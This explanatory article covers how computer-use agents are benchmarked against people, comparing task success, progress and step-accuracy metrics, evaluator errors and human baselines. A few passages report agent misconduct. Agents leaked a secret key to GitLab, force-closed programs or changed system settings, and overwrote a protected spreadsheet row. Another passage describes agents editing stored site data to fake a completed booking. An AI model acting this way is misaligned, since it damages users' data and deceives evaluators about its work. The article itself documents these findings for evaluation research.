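# Measuring the gap between people and AI agents on computer-use tasks

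## How computer-use agents are tested

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a computer's screen and using its mouse and keyboard, sometimes with code or a command line as well. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language, such as "copy the totals from these invoices into a spreadsheet." Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex are two commercial examples. Researchers test these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for each, and often compare an agent's score with people's scores on the same tasks.

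The human gap in computer use is the difference between the human score and the agent's score. The gap for the same agent can look small or large depending on whether testers count finished tasks, completed parts of tasks, or correct individual actions.

### What happens in a run

A run is one attempt, by an agent or a person, at one task. In OSWorld, the desktop benchmark that Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *OSWORLD* (2024), each run takes place on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. Testers can restore this machine to a saved state, so every attempt at a task begins with the same files and open windows. Any damage an agent does is confined to the virtual machine.

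A test run is a loop of steps. In each step, the agent receives an observation, usually a screenshot of the whole desktop, and then issues an action. Some set-ups add the accessibility tree to the observation. This is a text listing of the buttons and fields on the screen, which operating systems provide for screen readers and other accessibility tools. In OSWorld, an action is a short piece of Python code that controls the mouse or keyboard. For example, `click(300, 540)` clicks at that point on the screen, and `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')` copies. The machine executes the code, the desktop changes, and the agent gets a new screenshot for the next step.

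An agent observes only part of the computer's state. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) writes the state at time *t* as *s<sub>t</sub>*, which includes every running process, and the agent's observation as *o<sub>t</sub>*, such as the window in front. The agent picks an action *a<sub>t</sub>* based on *o<sub>t</sub>* and the instruction, and the run is recorded as a trajectory, the sequence of pairs (*o*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub>), (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>) and so on. The difference between state and observation matters for scoring because a spreadsheet can look finished on the screen while the file on the disk is still the old version.

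The agent can end the run by choosing DONE if it judges the task finished or FAIL if it judges the task impossible. FAIL is the correct answer for thirty of OSWorld's tasks, which ask for features the software lacks. If the agent doesn't end the run, the run stops when the agent has used up its step budget, the maximum number of steps the testers allow. Xie and colleagues allowed 15. The budget can change a score considerably. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong research group that maintains OSWorld, reran many agents for its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) and found that OpenAI's o3 model finished between 9.1% and 23.0% of the tasks, depending on the budget.

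The amount an agent can do in one step also varies, because some set-ups let it send several actions at once. When XLANG Lab tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the model averaged about 482 tool calls (single commands to the computer) in 103 steps per task with batching, and about 190 steps when limited to one call per step. A step count therefore means little unless one knows what the testers let the agent do in each step.

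### One task from instruction to score

In one OSWorld task, a user wants help getting rid of "all the tracking things that Amazon might have saved". The user never mentions cookies, the small files websites use to store information about a visitor, so the agent has to work out that those are what to delete.

Before the run, a script restores the virtual machine and prepares the browser, Chrome. A competent run might then go like this:

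1. The agent opens Chrome's settings.
2. It goes to the privacy page.
3. It opens the list of data that websites have stored.
4. It types "amazon" in the search box.
5. It clicks the delete button.
6. It confirms the deletion.
7. It issues DONE.

That is seven steps, well inside a budget of 15.

The evaluator, which can be a program, an AI model or a person, then decides how much credit the run earns. Here it is a program that fetches the cookie data from the virtual machine and looks for Amazon's cookies. The run scores 1 if none remain and 0 otherwise. An agent that stopped at the confirmation box scores 0, the same as an agent that never opened the settings.

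The evaluator program checks only the final state, the condition of the computer when the run stops, and not the steps the agent took. This is deliberate, because older tests compared the agent's clicks with one recorded solution and marked down agents that took a different but valid path. The drawback is that the evaluator checks only what its author thought to include. If it checks only that Amazon's cookies are gone, an agent that deleted every website's cookies, logging the user out everywhere, would get full marks.

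Some outcomes are hard to check with a program, such as whether an email has the right tone. For these, *OSWORLD 2.0* uses an AI model that judges the result by answering a list of yes-or-no questions. These judgments make up 11.53% of the total score and no more than half of the credit for any one task. People judge the results mostly when agents work on live websites, which testers cannot reset or inspect from the inside.

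### Counting tasks, parts and steps

Suppose an agent attempts *N* tasks, one run each. The **task success rate** is the share of tasks it completed in full:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the final state of task *i* meets every condition and 0 if it misses even one.

The **progress score** gives credit for parts. It needs checkpoints, which are separate conditions on the final state that each earn a portion of the task's credit. If task *i* has *C<sub>i</sub>* checkpoints and the agent's run passes *c<sub>i</sub>* of them, then

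$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{c_i}{C_i}$$

If a benchmark weights some checkpoints more than others, its score uses the sums of their weights instead of the counts. A few benchmarks use subgoals rather than checkpoints. These are intermediate aims that an evaluator judges from the steps of the run, not from its end.

**Step accuracy** leaves the result of the task aside and looks at single steps. If the run for task *i* has *T<sub>i</sub>* steps and *r<sub>i</sub>* of them were right, then

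$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{r_i}{T_i}$$

A step can count as right if it matches what a person did in a recording of the same task, or if it brings a subgoal nearer. Some studies pool the steps from all runs before calculating the share that were right, which gives long runs more weight than averaging each run's share would.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A user asks an agent to save the receipt from a hotel's email in the Receipts folder, thank the hotel by email, archive the hotel's email, and enter the date and total in the next empty row of an expenses spreadsheet. The task has five equally weighted checkpoints: the receipt is in the folder, the thanks are in the Sent folder, the hotel's email is in the archive, the date is in the new row, and so is the total. The testers compare the agent's ten steps with a recording of a person doing the task correctly.

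| Step | What the agent does | Matches the person? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the hotel's email | Yes |
| 2 | Saves the attached receipt in the Receipts folder | Yes |
| 3 | Clicks Reply | Yes |
| 4 | Types a line of thanks and sends it | Yes |
| 5 | Moves the email to the archive | Yes |
| 6 | Opens the expenses spreadsheet | Yes |
| 7 | Types the date in the first empty row | Yes |
| 8 | Types the amount before tax instead of the total | No |
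| 9 | Saves the spreadsheet | Yes |
| 10 | Issues DONE | Yes |

Nine of the ten steps match, so step accuracy is 90%. Four of the five checkpoints pass, so the progress score is 80%. The total is wrong, so the task success rate is 0%. Step accuracy also depends on the judge, because one who asked whether each step brought a subgoal nearer would probably reject step 10 too, lowering step accuracy to 80%.

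All three numbers describe the same run with the same single mistake. A developer looking for the fault might want the 90%, but whoever reimburses the user will care that the total is wrong. Sager and colleagues recommend the task success rate as the primary measure because one error in a long run can have serious consequences but barely change a step-level score.

Real runs are usually longer and messier than the invented one. Runs in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of 305 tasks in which human annotators judged the agents' steps, averaged 55.1 steps. Of those steps, 59.8% advanced a subgoal and 10.6% completed one.

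Publications use different names for the same metrics. The task success rate is also called binary accuracy, binary completion or strict accuracy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, charts binary accuracy for OSWorld 2.0 and reports the progress score alongside it as "partial score". The similar term "partial match" is an older name for step accuracy.

### OSWorld, OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0

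OSWorld (2024) has 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system, in programs such as Chrome, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. Of these, 101 involve more than one application. The median task took a person just under two minutes. When Xie and colleagues published it, the best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks, compared with 72.36% for people.

OSWorld-Verified (July 2025) is a corrected version of OSWorld. Users had reported about 300 faults, including websites that had changed since 2024, ambiguous instructions, and evaluators that marked correct answers wrong. XLANG Lab fixed them mostly by changing the evaluators rather than the tasks. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and often fail to start, so XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page allows testers to leave them out. A published score may therefore be based on either 369 or 361 tasks.

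OSWorld 2.0 (June 2026) is a separate and much harder benchmark of 108 workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one workflow, the agent must file an expense claim by following a written policy, collecting receipts from an email account and a bank website, and reacting to a message that arrives while it works. Evaluators score the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task.

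### What a claim about the gap has to state

In XLANG Lab's main evaluation for *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of the tasks and earned a progress score of 54.8% in the same runs, with a budget of 500 steps. It left roughly four workflows in five incomplete, though someone who reads only the progress score might conclude that it can do about half of a professional's computer work.

Those two figures date from June 2026. By December 2026, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had finished 44.33% of tasks and had a progress score of 77.67%, according to the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the benchmark. Both figures were more than 20 points higher than in June, but the gap between them had barely changed, from 34 points to 33.

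A claim about the gap between people and agents has to name its measure and include a human baseline, the score that people get on the same tasks under stated conditions. OSWorld's human baseline is 72.36%, and claims that agents have overtaken people rest on this figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, and *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) puts the leading agents of July 2026 above 85%. These results apply to two-minute tasks. For OSWorld 2.0, the headline human figure is a time, 1.6 hours, which can't be compared directly with an agent score of 20.6%.

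The last requirement is a statement of uncertainty, because an agent's score will vary when it repeats the same tasks and would vary more on a different set of tasks. This is usually a confidence interval, a range computed from the data by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions, normally 95%. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study in which agents carried out commands that blind users had issued, is a good example. Its best model, GPT-5, succeeded on 52.5% of commands, with a 95% interval from 49.8% to 55.3%. The study also reports that in attempts GPT-5 only partly finished, it completed 68.3% of the required steps before the breakdown.

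Leaderboards often include less detail. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, the company's copy of the official results from August 2026, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much results vary between runs) of 0.0. That entry is based on one run, so the 0.0 doesn't show how much the score would vary if the test were repeated.

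## Measuring full completion: the task success rate

The task success rate depends on how the evaluator decides whether a task is finished. Desktop benchmarks mostly use end-state evaluation, which examines the files, settings and records the agent left behind, as in the Amazon cookie task.

### How an evaluator reaches a verdict

Each OSWorld task has a configuration file that specifies its check. The file names a getter function, which fetches evidence from the virtual machine, and an evaluator function, which compares this evidence with the expected result. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 evaluator functions for the benchmark and spent about two hours per task building and testing the check.

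One OSWorld task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. In outline, the check has four stages:

1. A script prepares the evidence. It can bring a window to the front and save an open file, so an agent that forgot to save may still pass.
2. A getter copies the document out of the virtual machine.
3. Another getter fetches a reference copy, in which the task's author has already changed the spacing.
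4. The evaluator function reads the line spacing in both files and returns 1 if they match.

A word processor treats the blank line between the two paragraphs as a paragraph of its own, so someone who selects both paragraphs at once reformats the blank line too, while someone who formats them one at a time doesn't. Either result would satisfy the user, but a single reference copy can match only one of them. For cases like this, XLANG Lab stored several reference answers and gave full marks for a match with any of them.

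Comparing files works for tasks that end in a document or a table. In *Spider2-V* (2024), a data-science benchmark that uses OSWorld's format, one evaluator compares the query results the agent saved with the author's own. Other tasks need different evidence. One task in *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) is to change the folder where the VLC media player stores recordings, and the evaluator looks up the folder in VLC's settings file. Scenes in the 3D program Blender aren't readable as text, so the evaluator in *DeskCraft* (2026) runs Blender in the background with a script that lists the scene's contents.

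For tasks done on a website, the evidence of completion is usually on the server. In *UI-Mate* (2026), 88 of 100 tasks have evaluators that check the stored data of business applications. For *OSWORLD 2.0*, XLANG Lab built its own versions of email, banking and chat sites. A script loads each site's data before the run, and the evaluator reads it afterwards. A page redesign can't break this kind of check, but it often breaks one that reads the page itself.

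On infeasible tasks, the evaluator checks the agent's last action instead of the end state. *AnyAct* (2026) describes the rule for a subset of 198 OSWorld tasks, 21 of them infeasible. A run on an infeasible task scores 1 if it ends in FAIL and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent's reason for giving up. An agent that issued FAIL immediately on every task would score 10.6% on that subset and 8.1% on all of OSWorld, where 30 of 369 tasks are infeasible. Of the 26 agent set-ups that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024, 21 scored below 8.1%.

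When no program can check the result, a model or a person has to judge it. XLANG Lab compared the model judges for *OSWORLD 2.0* with human annotators on three saved states from each of 20 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which became the official judge, agreed with the annotators on 98.5% of checkpoints. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 93% to 95%, and in some of the disagreements they were stricter than the annotators.

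Sometimes the check itself breaks. The evaluators in *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers several operating systems, can return PASS, FAIL, UNDETERMINED or ERROR. A benchmark with only two verdicts has to record a broken check as a failure or leave the run out, and the choice changes the score.

OSWorld's official score also differs slightly from a strict task success rate, because some of its evaluators return fractions and the score is the mean of all their results. *Work2Skill* (2026) reports both the mean score and the share of tasks earning full credit for 286 OSWorld-Verified tasks. GPT-5.5 had a mean score of 74.47 and earned full credit on 70.98% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 had a mean score of 79.23 and earned full credit on 77.97%. Opus 4.8 led by 4.8 points on the mean and by 7.0 points on full completion.

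### What a pass rate captures and what it discards

If the evaluator checks everything the user cares about, a pass means the user can use the result. Someone who asks an agent to fill in an expense claim wants to know how often the claim will come back correct, and the task success rate measures this directly. If a claim has one wrong account code, a person still has to find it, which may take nearly as long as filling in the form.

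Every failed run scores 0, no matter how close it came, and the score doesn't show why it failed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts 122 failed runs by cause. In 39.3% of them, the agent didn't check its work or ignored what the screen showed, and in 35.2% the plan was at fault. In only 13.9%, the agent failed to carry out the plan, for example by clicking the wrong control. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". A developer would fix that differently from a bad plan, but both lower the success rate by the same amount.

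A pass also doesn't show how the agent succeeded. XLANG Lab added separate safety checks to some *OSWORLD 2.0* tasks for this reason. In one case, an agent uploaded a project to the code-hosting site GitLab as asked, but included a file with a secret access key. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also bypassed the visible interface in 72 of their 216 runs, for instance by force-closing programs or changing system settings. These findings appear in a safety report and don't affect the task success rate.

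### An audit of failed runs

Dong and colleagues sampled 150 published runs that had scored zero, taken from five benchmarks, and could attribute only 122 of the failures to the agent. Of the 150 runs, 57 came from OSWorld-Verified and 24 from WorkArena, a set of office tasks in the business software ServiceNow. Another 23 each came from WebArena, which uses copies of shops, forums and similar sites; VisualWebArena, where tasks depend on images; and AssistantBench, whose questions are answered from the live web.

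GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each reviewed every run's screenshots, actions and reasoning without seeing the other's labels. They classified each run as a genuine failure, an evaluator error, a broken task or unclear. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause. The final labels came from people for those 104 runs and from the models' shared verdict for the other 46.

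| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | Evaluator errors | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the FAIL verdicts were wrong. Evaluator errors, where the agent had done the task but the evaluator rejected it, account for 10.7 points, and broken tasks for 4.7 (the sum differs because of rounding). Another five runs were unclear.

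The errors come from how each benchmark checks its results. WebArena compares the text of an answer with a stored answer, and it marked an agent's correct list of five book recommendations as a failure. AssistantBench depends on the live web, where one agent looking for a place to eat ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. One OSWorld task concerned the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. WorkArena reads records and fields directly, and the audit found no wrong verdicts there.

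The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is 10.4% to 22.0%, but it reflects only the size of the sample, not disagreement among reviewers. On the 104 runs that all four reviewed, the share they called wrong ranged from 7.7% for the Claude model to 20.2% for one of the human groups. That set deliberately included the hardest cases, so reviewers would probably agree more often on ordinary runs. The rates for single benchmarks are even less certain. WorkArena had no errors in 24 runs, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

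### What the errors do to a score

If the audit's rates applied to two agents with recorded scores of 20% and 85%, the corrections would be as follows.

| Per 100 tasks | Agent scored at 20% | Agent scored at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures | 80 | 15 |
| Evaluator errors among them | 8.5 | 1.6 |
| Broken tasks among them | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Score if evaluator errors count as passes | 28.5% | 86.6% |
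| Score if broken tasks are also left out | 29.6% | 87.2% |

The weaker agent gains almost ten points and the stronger one about two, because the weaker agent has more failures to correct. The calculation excludes broken tasks because nobody could have completed them.

The same error rate is unlikely to hold for both agents, though. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks were impossible, they would account for 5 of the weaker agent's 80 failures (about 6%) but 5 of the stronger agent's 15 (a third). An agent near the top of a benchmark has already passed most of the sound tasks, so flawed tasks cause a larger share of its failures. The table therefore probably understates the correction at 85%.

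People's runs go through the same evaluators. Correcting only the agent's score would make the comparison with people unfair in a new way.

### The opposite error

Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their audit could only push scores up. Evaluators can also pass runs that didn't complete the task. Let *S* be the recorded success rate, *f* the share of FAIL verdicts that were evaluator errors and *q* the share of PASS verdicts that were wrong. Leaving broken tasks aside, the true rate is

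$$S_{\text{true}} = S(1-q) + (1-S)f$$

With *f* at 10.7%, the two errors cancel when *q*, the share of passes that are false, equals *f*(1 − *S*)/*S*. For the agent scored at 20%, that would require 43% of its passes to be false, so its true score is very likely higher than its recorded one. For the agent scored at 85%, the errors cancel at 1.9%, so if 2% of its passes were false, its true score would be slightly below 85%. Without an audit of passes, we can't tell whether a leading agent's score is too high or too low.

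False passes come from checks that leave out part of what the task requires. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route, but the evaluator checks only the places along the way. A driving route through the same places would pass, even if the agent wasn't trying to trick the evaluator.

In other cases the agent finds a loophole, such as editing a website's stored data to make it look as though a booking went through. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists such loopholes among the common causes of misleading agent scores. False passes are also harder to notice than false failures, because a developer has a reason to complain when an agent does the work and scores 0, but few people investigate a score that is too high.

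### Repairing the checks

XLANG Lab's repair of OSWorld, which produced OSWorld-Verified, dealt mainly with false failures. About ten people worked on it for roughly two months, even though Xie and colleagues had put over 400 hours into checking the tasks before the first release. The main changes were these:

- **Changed websites.** Some evaluators now check a page's address instead of its underlying code, which changes whenever the site's owner redesigns it.
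- **Blocked or expired tasks.** XLANG Lab replaced some sites that turn away automated visitors and extended booking periods from four months to more than eight.
- **Overly strict comparisons.** Evaluators now tolerate small differences in colour and ignore a missing dollar sign in a currency column.
- **Vague instructions.** Some tasks now state the file format, the exact location or the tools allowed, such as only the built-in features of GIMP.

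Some tasks marked infeasible turned out to be possible. For example, an agent could customise the background of the code editor VS Code by installing an extension, an option overlooked when the tasks were labelled.

More tolerant checks can create false passes, however. A document comparison loose enough to accept an extra space may also accept a wrong digit. One round of repairs isn't enough either. Dong and colleagues took their OSWorld runs from the repaired version, and 10 of the 57 verdicts were still wrong.

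*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) argues that this is why one round of human review isn't enough. It introduces BenchGuard, a tool that looks for mismatches between a task's instruction, reference answer, evaluator and environment, and leaves experts to decide on the repairs. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* describes a simpler warning sign, a task that no agent passes in many attempts, and advises suspecting the task or the evaluator before the agents.

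Before releasing OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab checked for both false passes and false failures. A coding agent wrote tests for each task's evaluator, and two people then completed the task from start to finish. Several leading agents then attempted it, and reviewers read the runs for solutions that the task's author hadn't foreseen. The reviewers looked for ways to earn credit through files, browser storage or other unintended routes, and for correct work that lost credit over harmless formatting. If they could define the acceptable answers, they loosened the check. Otherwise they tightened the instruction or dropped the task.

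*EnvOS* (2026) describes a more systematic test, in which the evaluator has to score known results before any agent runs. Some are correct, some contain deliberate errors and some are near misses. Testers can then see whether the evaluator rejects correct results or accepts wrong ones.

Evaluator errors matter more on long tasks, because a run must pass every checkpoint to count as complete. An average OSWorld 2.0 task has about 27 checkpoints. If each one wrongly rejected correct work once in 200 times, independently of the others, about one in eight perfect runs would count as a failure.

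## Measuring progress: credit for part of a task

A progress score gives an agent credit for the parts of a task it got right, even if it didn't finish. How much credit it gets depends on choices the task designers make before any agent runs.

### Choosing and weighting checkpoints

An author has to decide which conditions count and how much each is worth. Let *w<sub>ij</sub>* be the weight of checkpoint *j* in task *i*, and let *p<sub>ij</sub>* be 1 if the final state passes that checkpoint and 0 if it doesn't. Progress on the task is then

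$$P_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

and the progress score *P* is the average of *P<sub>i</sub>* over all tasks.

In the invented hotel task, the same run can get different scores depending on how the task's author weights or groups the checkpoints. The agent's only mistake was the total it typed in the spreadsheet, so it scored 80% on five equal checkpoints. It would score 50% if the author gave the total four times the weight of each other checkpoint, and 75% if the author combined the date and the total into one checkpoint, "the new row is right".

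XLANG Lab tries to limit this arbitrariness through review. For *OSWORLD 2.0*, two people complete each task and check that its checkpoints cover the main workflow, have balanced weights, and reflect real progress rather than trivial intermediate states.

Other benchmarks grade each part of a task on a scale instead of passing or failing it. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 77 everyday requests that agents carry out on the live web, such as finding a studio flat to rent within a budget. For each task, at least three people agree on the components of the answer (4.3 on average), the weight of each component, and written descriptions of what earns 1, 3 or 5 points. An AI judge gives each component 1 to 5 points, and the task's score is the weighted average as a percentage of 5. An answer that misses every component therefore still scores 20%, and only an output that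 breaks the required format scores 0.

### Any order, or one step after another

OSWorld 2.0 checks only the final state, so the order of the work doesn't matter. The agent in the hotel task can archive the email before or after it fills in the spreadsheet. But an agent gets no credit for work it did and later undid.

AgentBoard (2024), a benchmark that tests language-model agents in games, simulated homes and websites, took a different approach. Its progress rate records the best state the agent has reached so far. With *K* subgoals, the progress rate after step *t* is

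$$r_t = \max_{0 \le i \le t}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i, g_k)$$

where *f*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *g<sub>k</sub>*) is 1 if the state after step *i* satisfies subgoal *k* and 0 otherwise. An agent that files the receipt and then deletes it by accident keeps the credit for filing under this rule. A check of the final state would take it away.

A stricter method counts only the steps an agent completes before it goes wrong. In *Are We There Yet?*, the study of blind users' commands, four annotators carried out each command themselves to find the shortest sequence of steps that completes it. If that sequence has *r<sub>i</sub>* steps and the agent completes *c<sub>i</sub>* of them before going wrong, its progress is *c<sub>i</sub>*/*r<sub>i</sub>*. The hotel run went wrong at step 8 of 10, so it would score 70%, even though the agent saved the spreadsheet correctly afterwards.

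### Holding back credit for finishing

Some benchmarks reserve part of the credit for complete success. The best-known rule comes from TheAgentCompany (2024), a benchmark of office work in a simulated software company:

$$P_i^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}P_i + \tfrac{1}{2}s_i$$

As before, *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise. The hotel run would earn 40%, and no unfinished run can reach 50%. Averaged over a benchmark, the rule gives the midpoint between the progress score and the task success rate. The choice of one half is a judgment.

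### Results on OSWorld 2.0

Since a finished task has a progress of 100%, the progress score splits into two parts:

$$P = S + (1-S)\,U$$

Here *S* is the task success rate and *U* is the average progress on the tasks the agent did not finish. The table gives the published results for seven models with a budget of 500 steps, and the last column shows *U* calculated from them.

| Model | Tool calls per step | Success rate | Progress score | Progress on unfinished tasks |
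|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 37.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 40.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | 18.6% |
| Kimi 2.6 | One | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18.3% |
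| Qwen 3.7-Plus | One | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19.2% |

The Claude models and GPT-5.5 all get about 36% to 43% of the way through the tasks they fail. They differ much more in how many tasks they finish.

As a result, the two measures can rank the same models differently. GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 on progress, 49.5% to 48.9%, but trails it on success, 13.0% to 18.2%. Under TheAgentCompany's half-and-half rule, Opus 4.7 would lead 33.6% to 31.3%.

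XLANG Lab also found that GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%. GPT-5.5 often worked on files directly instead of through the programs on screen. Both agents failed a task that involved adding approved purchases to a workbook while new rules arrived by chat. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code and overwrote a protected row, while Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one colleague's approval.

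The reversal between those two models is weaker evidence than it looks, because a five-point difference is about six tasks out of 108. The 18.2% also probably covers a different number of tasks or runs, since 19 tasks out of 108 would be 17.6% and 20 would be 18.5%. When Opus 4.7 could make only one tool call per step, it finished 15 tasks to GPT-5.5's 14.

Claude Opus 4.8 with one call per step finished 20 tasks and GPT-5.5 finished 14, but their progress scores were nearly the same, at 49.3% and 49.5%.

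### Why half the checkpoints is not half the tasks

A short calculation shows how far apart progress and success can be.

Suppose that a task has *C* checkpoints and that an agent passes each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it finishes the task is

$$S = p^{\,C}$$

OSWorld 2.0 averages 27.25 checkpoints per task, so *C* is about 27. An agent that passed 97.8% of checkpoints would finish only 0.978<sup>27</sup>, or about 55%, of its tasks, and one that passed 54.8% would finish 0.548<sup>27</sup>, or about one task in eleven million. Even if every task had only five checkpoints, the second agent would finish about 5% of its tasks.

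Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of the tasks. An agent that passed or failed each checkpoint independently would need to pass about 94.3% of checkpoints to finish that many. Opus 4.8's successes must therefore cluster, so that it passes every checkpoint on some tasks and few or none on many others.

Clustering has two likely causes. Tasks differ in difficulty, so an agent may pass nearly every checkpoint on one and almost none on another. Checkpoints within a task also depend on each other, so an agent that misreads one receipt in an expense claim can get the amount, the category total and the grand total wrong.

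If an agent passed either every checkpoint in a task or none, its success rate would equal its progress score, 54.8%. Its actual success rate is well below that because most runs pass only some of the checkpoints. In XLANG Lab's study of agents' behaviour, 50.0% to 67.6% of runs, depending on the model, earned some credit without finishing the task. Among runs that earned any credit, the median score was 0.44.

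The same multiplication explains why small improvements can matter a lot when the pass rate is already high. With 27 independent checkpoints, raising the pass rate from 97.8% to 99% would raise the share of finished tasks from 55% to 76%, but the progress score by only 1.2 points.

### What happens on longer tasks

On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison finished more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none finished any that take longer.

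*OSWORLD 2.0* also says in its introduction that progress scores stay high on the longest workflows, but its own difficulty analysis makes this doubtful. Average progress across five models was below 30% on 76.3% of the tasks that take people more than two hours. The two statements could both be true if the strongest models did much better than the five-model average, but there is little evidence of high progress on the longest tasks.

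*OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of repetitive work, shows the pattern more clearly. Each of its 100 tasks repeats the same steps many times, as in entering a stack of receipts into an expense report or marking a class's exam papers. It measures success at three levels. A field is a single entry, such as a date. A subtask is one complete item, such as a receipt with all its fields correct. A task is the whole job, including closing steps such as sending the finished form.

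The best agent was GPT-5.4 with its built-in computer use. On tasks that people complete within 100 steps, it got 70.12% of fields right and finished 16.22% of tasks. On tasks that need 100 to 200 steps, it still got 66.46% of fields right but finished only 6.83% of tasks.

Agents often stopped too early. In one insurance claim with five supporting files, GPT-5.4 entered two of them, then moved on to the email meant to deliver the form. It didn't attach the files, typed the subject in the "To" field and never sent the message.

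### The human gap under different scoring rules

Wu and colleagues also had five people do the tasks, so OS-Marathon allows a comparison with the same people and agents at each level.

| Level | People | GPT-5.4 | Gap in points | GPT-5.4 as a share of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | 88.38% | 68.29% | 20.1 | 77% |
| Subtasks | 80.52% | 51.39% | 29.1 | 64% |
| Whole tasks | 82.62% | 11.53% | 71.1 | 14% |

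Someone could accurately say that the agent does about three-quarters as well as a person if they saw only the field scores, or about one-seventh as well if they saw only the whole-task scores.

People's scores barely change between the levels, while the agent's fall sharply. This could be because people correct their mistakes before submitting, or because their errors are concentrated in a few tasks while the agent's are spread over nearly all of them.

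In the table, people scored higher on whole tasks than on subtasks, which shouldn't happen if a whole task requires every subtask and both figures are averages over tasks. Wu and colleagues don't explain it. The check on whole tasks may be looser, or the subtask figure may count every receipt equally and so give more weight to long tasks. If the whole-task check is looser, a strict check would give people 80.52% at most, and the 71-point gap could be too wide.

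### Where to put the pass mark

EverydayBench converts graded component scores into a pass or fail result. An answer passes if its weighted score is at least 85% (a weighted average of 4.25 points out of 5) and no component scores below 3 points.

An agent can have a high average score and still fail most tasks. Huang and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on 25 of the tasks, once with a web browser it could operate and once with only a search tool. The average scores were 78.4% and 77.4%, but the agent passed only 8 of the 25 tasks (32.0%) each time. An average of 78% is about 3.9 points per component, close to "good" but below the pass mark.

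The pass mark is a choice, and the researchers tested the effect of changing it. The table covers 1,463 runs by 19 combinations of agent program and model, with the minimum of 3 points per component unchanged.

| Pass mark | All runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.86% | 85.71% | 81.82% |
| 80% | 44.09% | 75.32% | 74.03% |
| 85% | 31.72% | 54.55% | 54.55% |
| 90% | 18.39% | 33.77% | 33.77% |
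| 95% | 7.38% | 11.69% | 15.58% |

The same answers from Claude Opus 5.5 can produce a pass rate of 86% or 12%, depending on the score required to pass. The rate falls steeply because many answers score just below full marks. Among four of the highest-scoring combinations, 72% of the components that lost credit lost only one point.

Changing the pass mark affects the ranking of agents much less than their pass rates. For pass marks from 75% to 90%, the rank correlation with the order at 85% was at least 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. An agent's rank by average score can still differ from its rank by pass rate. GPT-6 Sol running in the Qwen Code program came seventeenth of 19 by average score and eighth by pass rate.

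A pass rate from a graded benchmark is a poor measure of the gap between agents and people unless people are held to the same pass mark. If a careful person would often score 88%, that person would often fail with a pass mark of 90%.

Graded scores are unstable for two other reasons. First, an AI judge doesn't always give the same answer the same grade. Across five rounds of judging the same 50 runs, the standard deviation was 4.51 points with a single prompt asking for an overall mark, and 1.41 points with the full method of rubrics and evidence checks. Second, web pages change. One set of answers averaged 68.98% when new and 61.42% thirty days later, because the judge checks claims against the current version of each cited page.

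### What an unfinished task is worth

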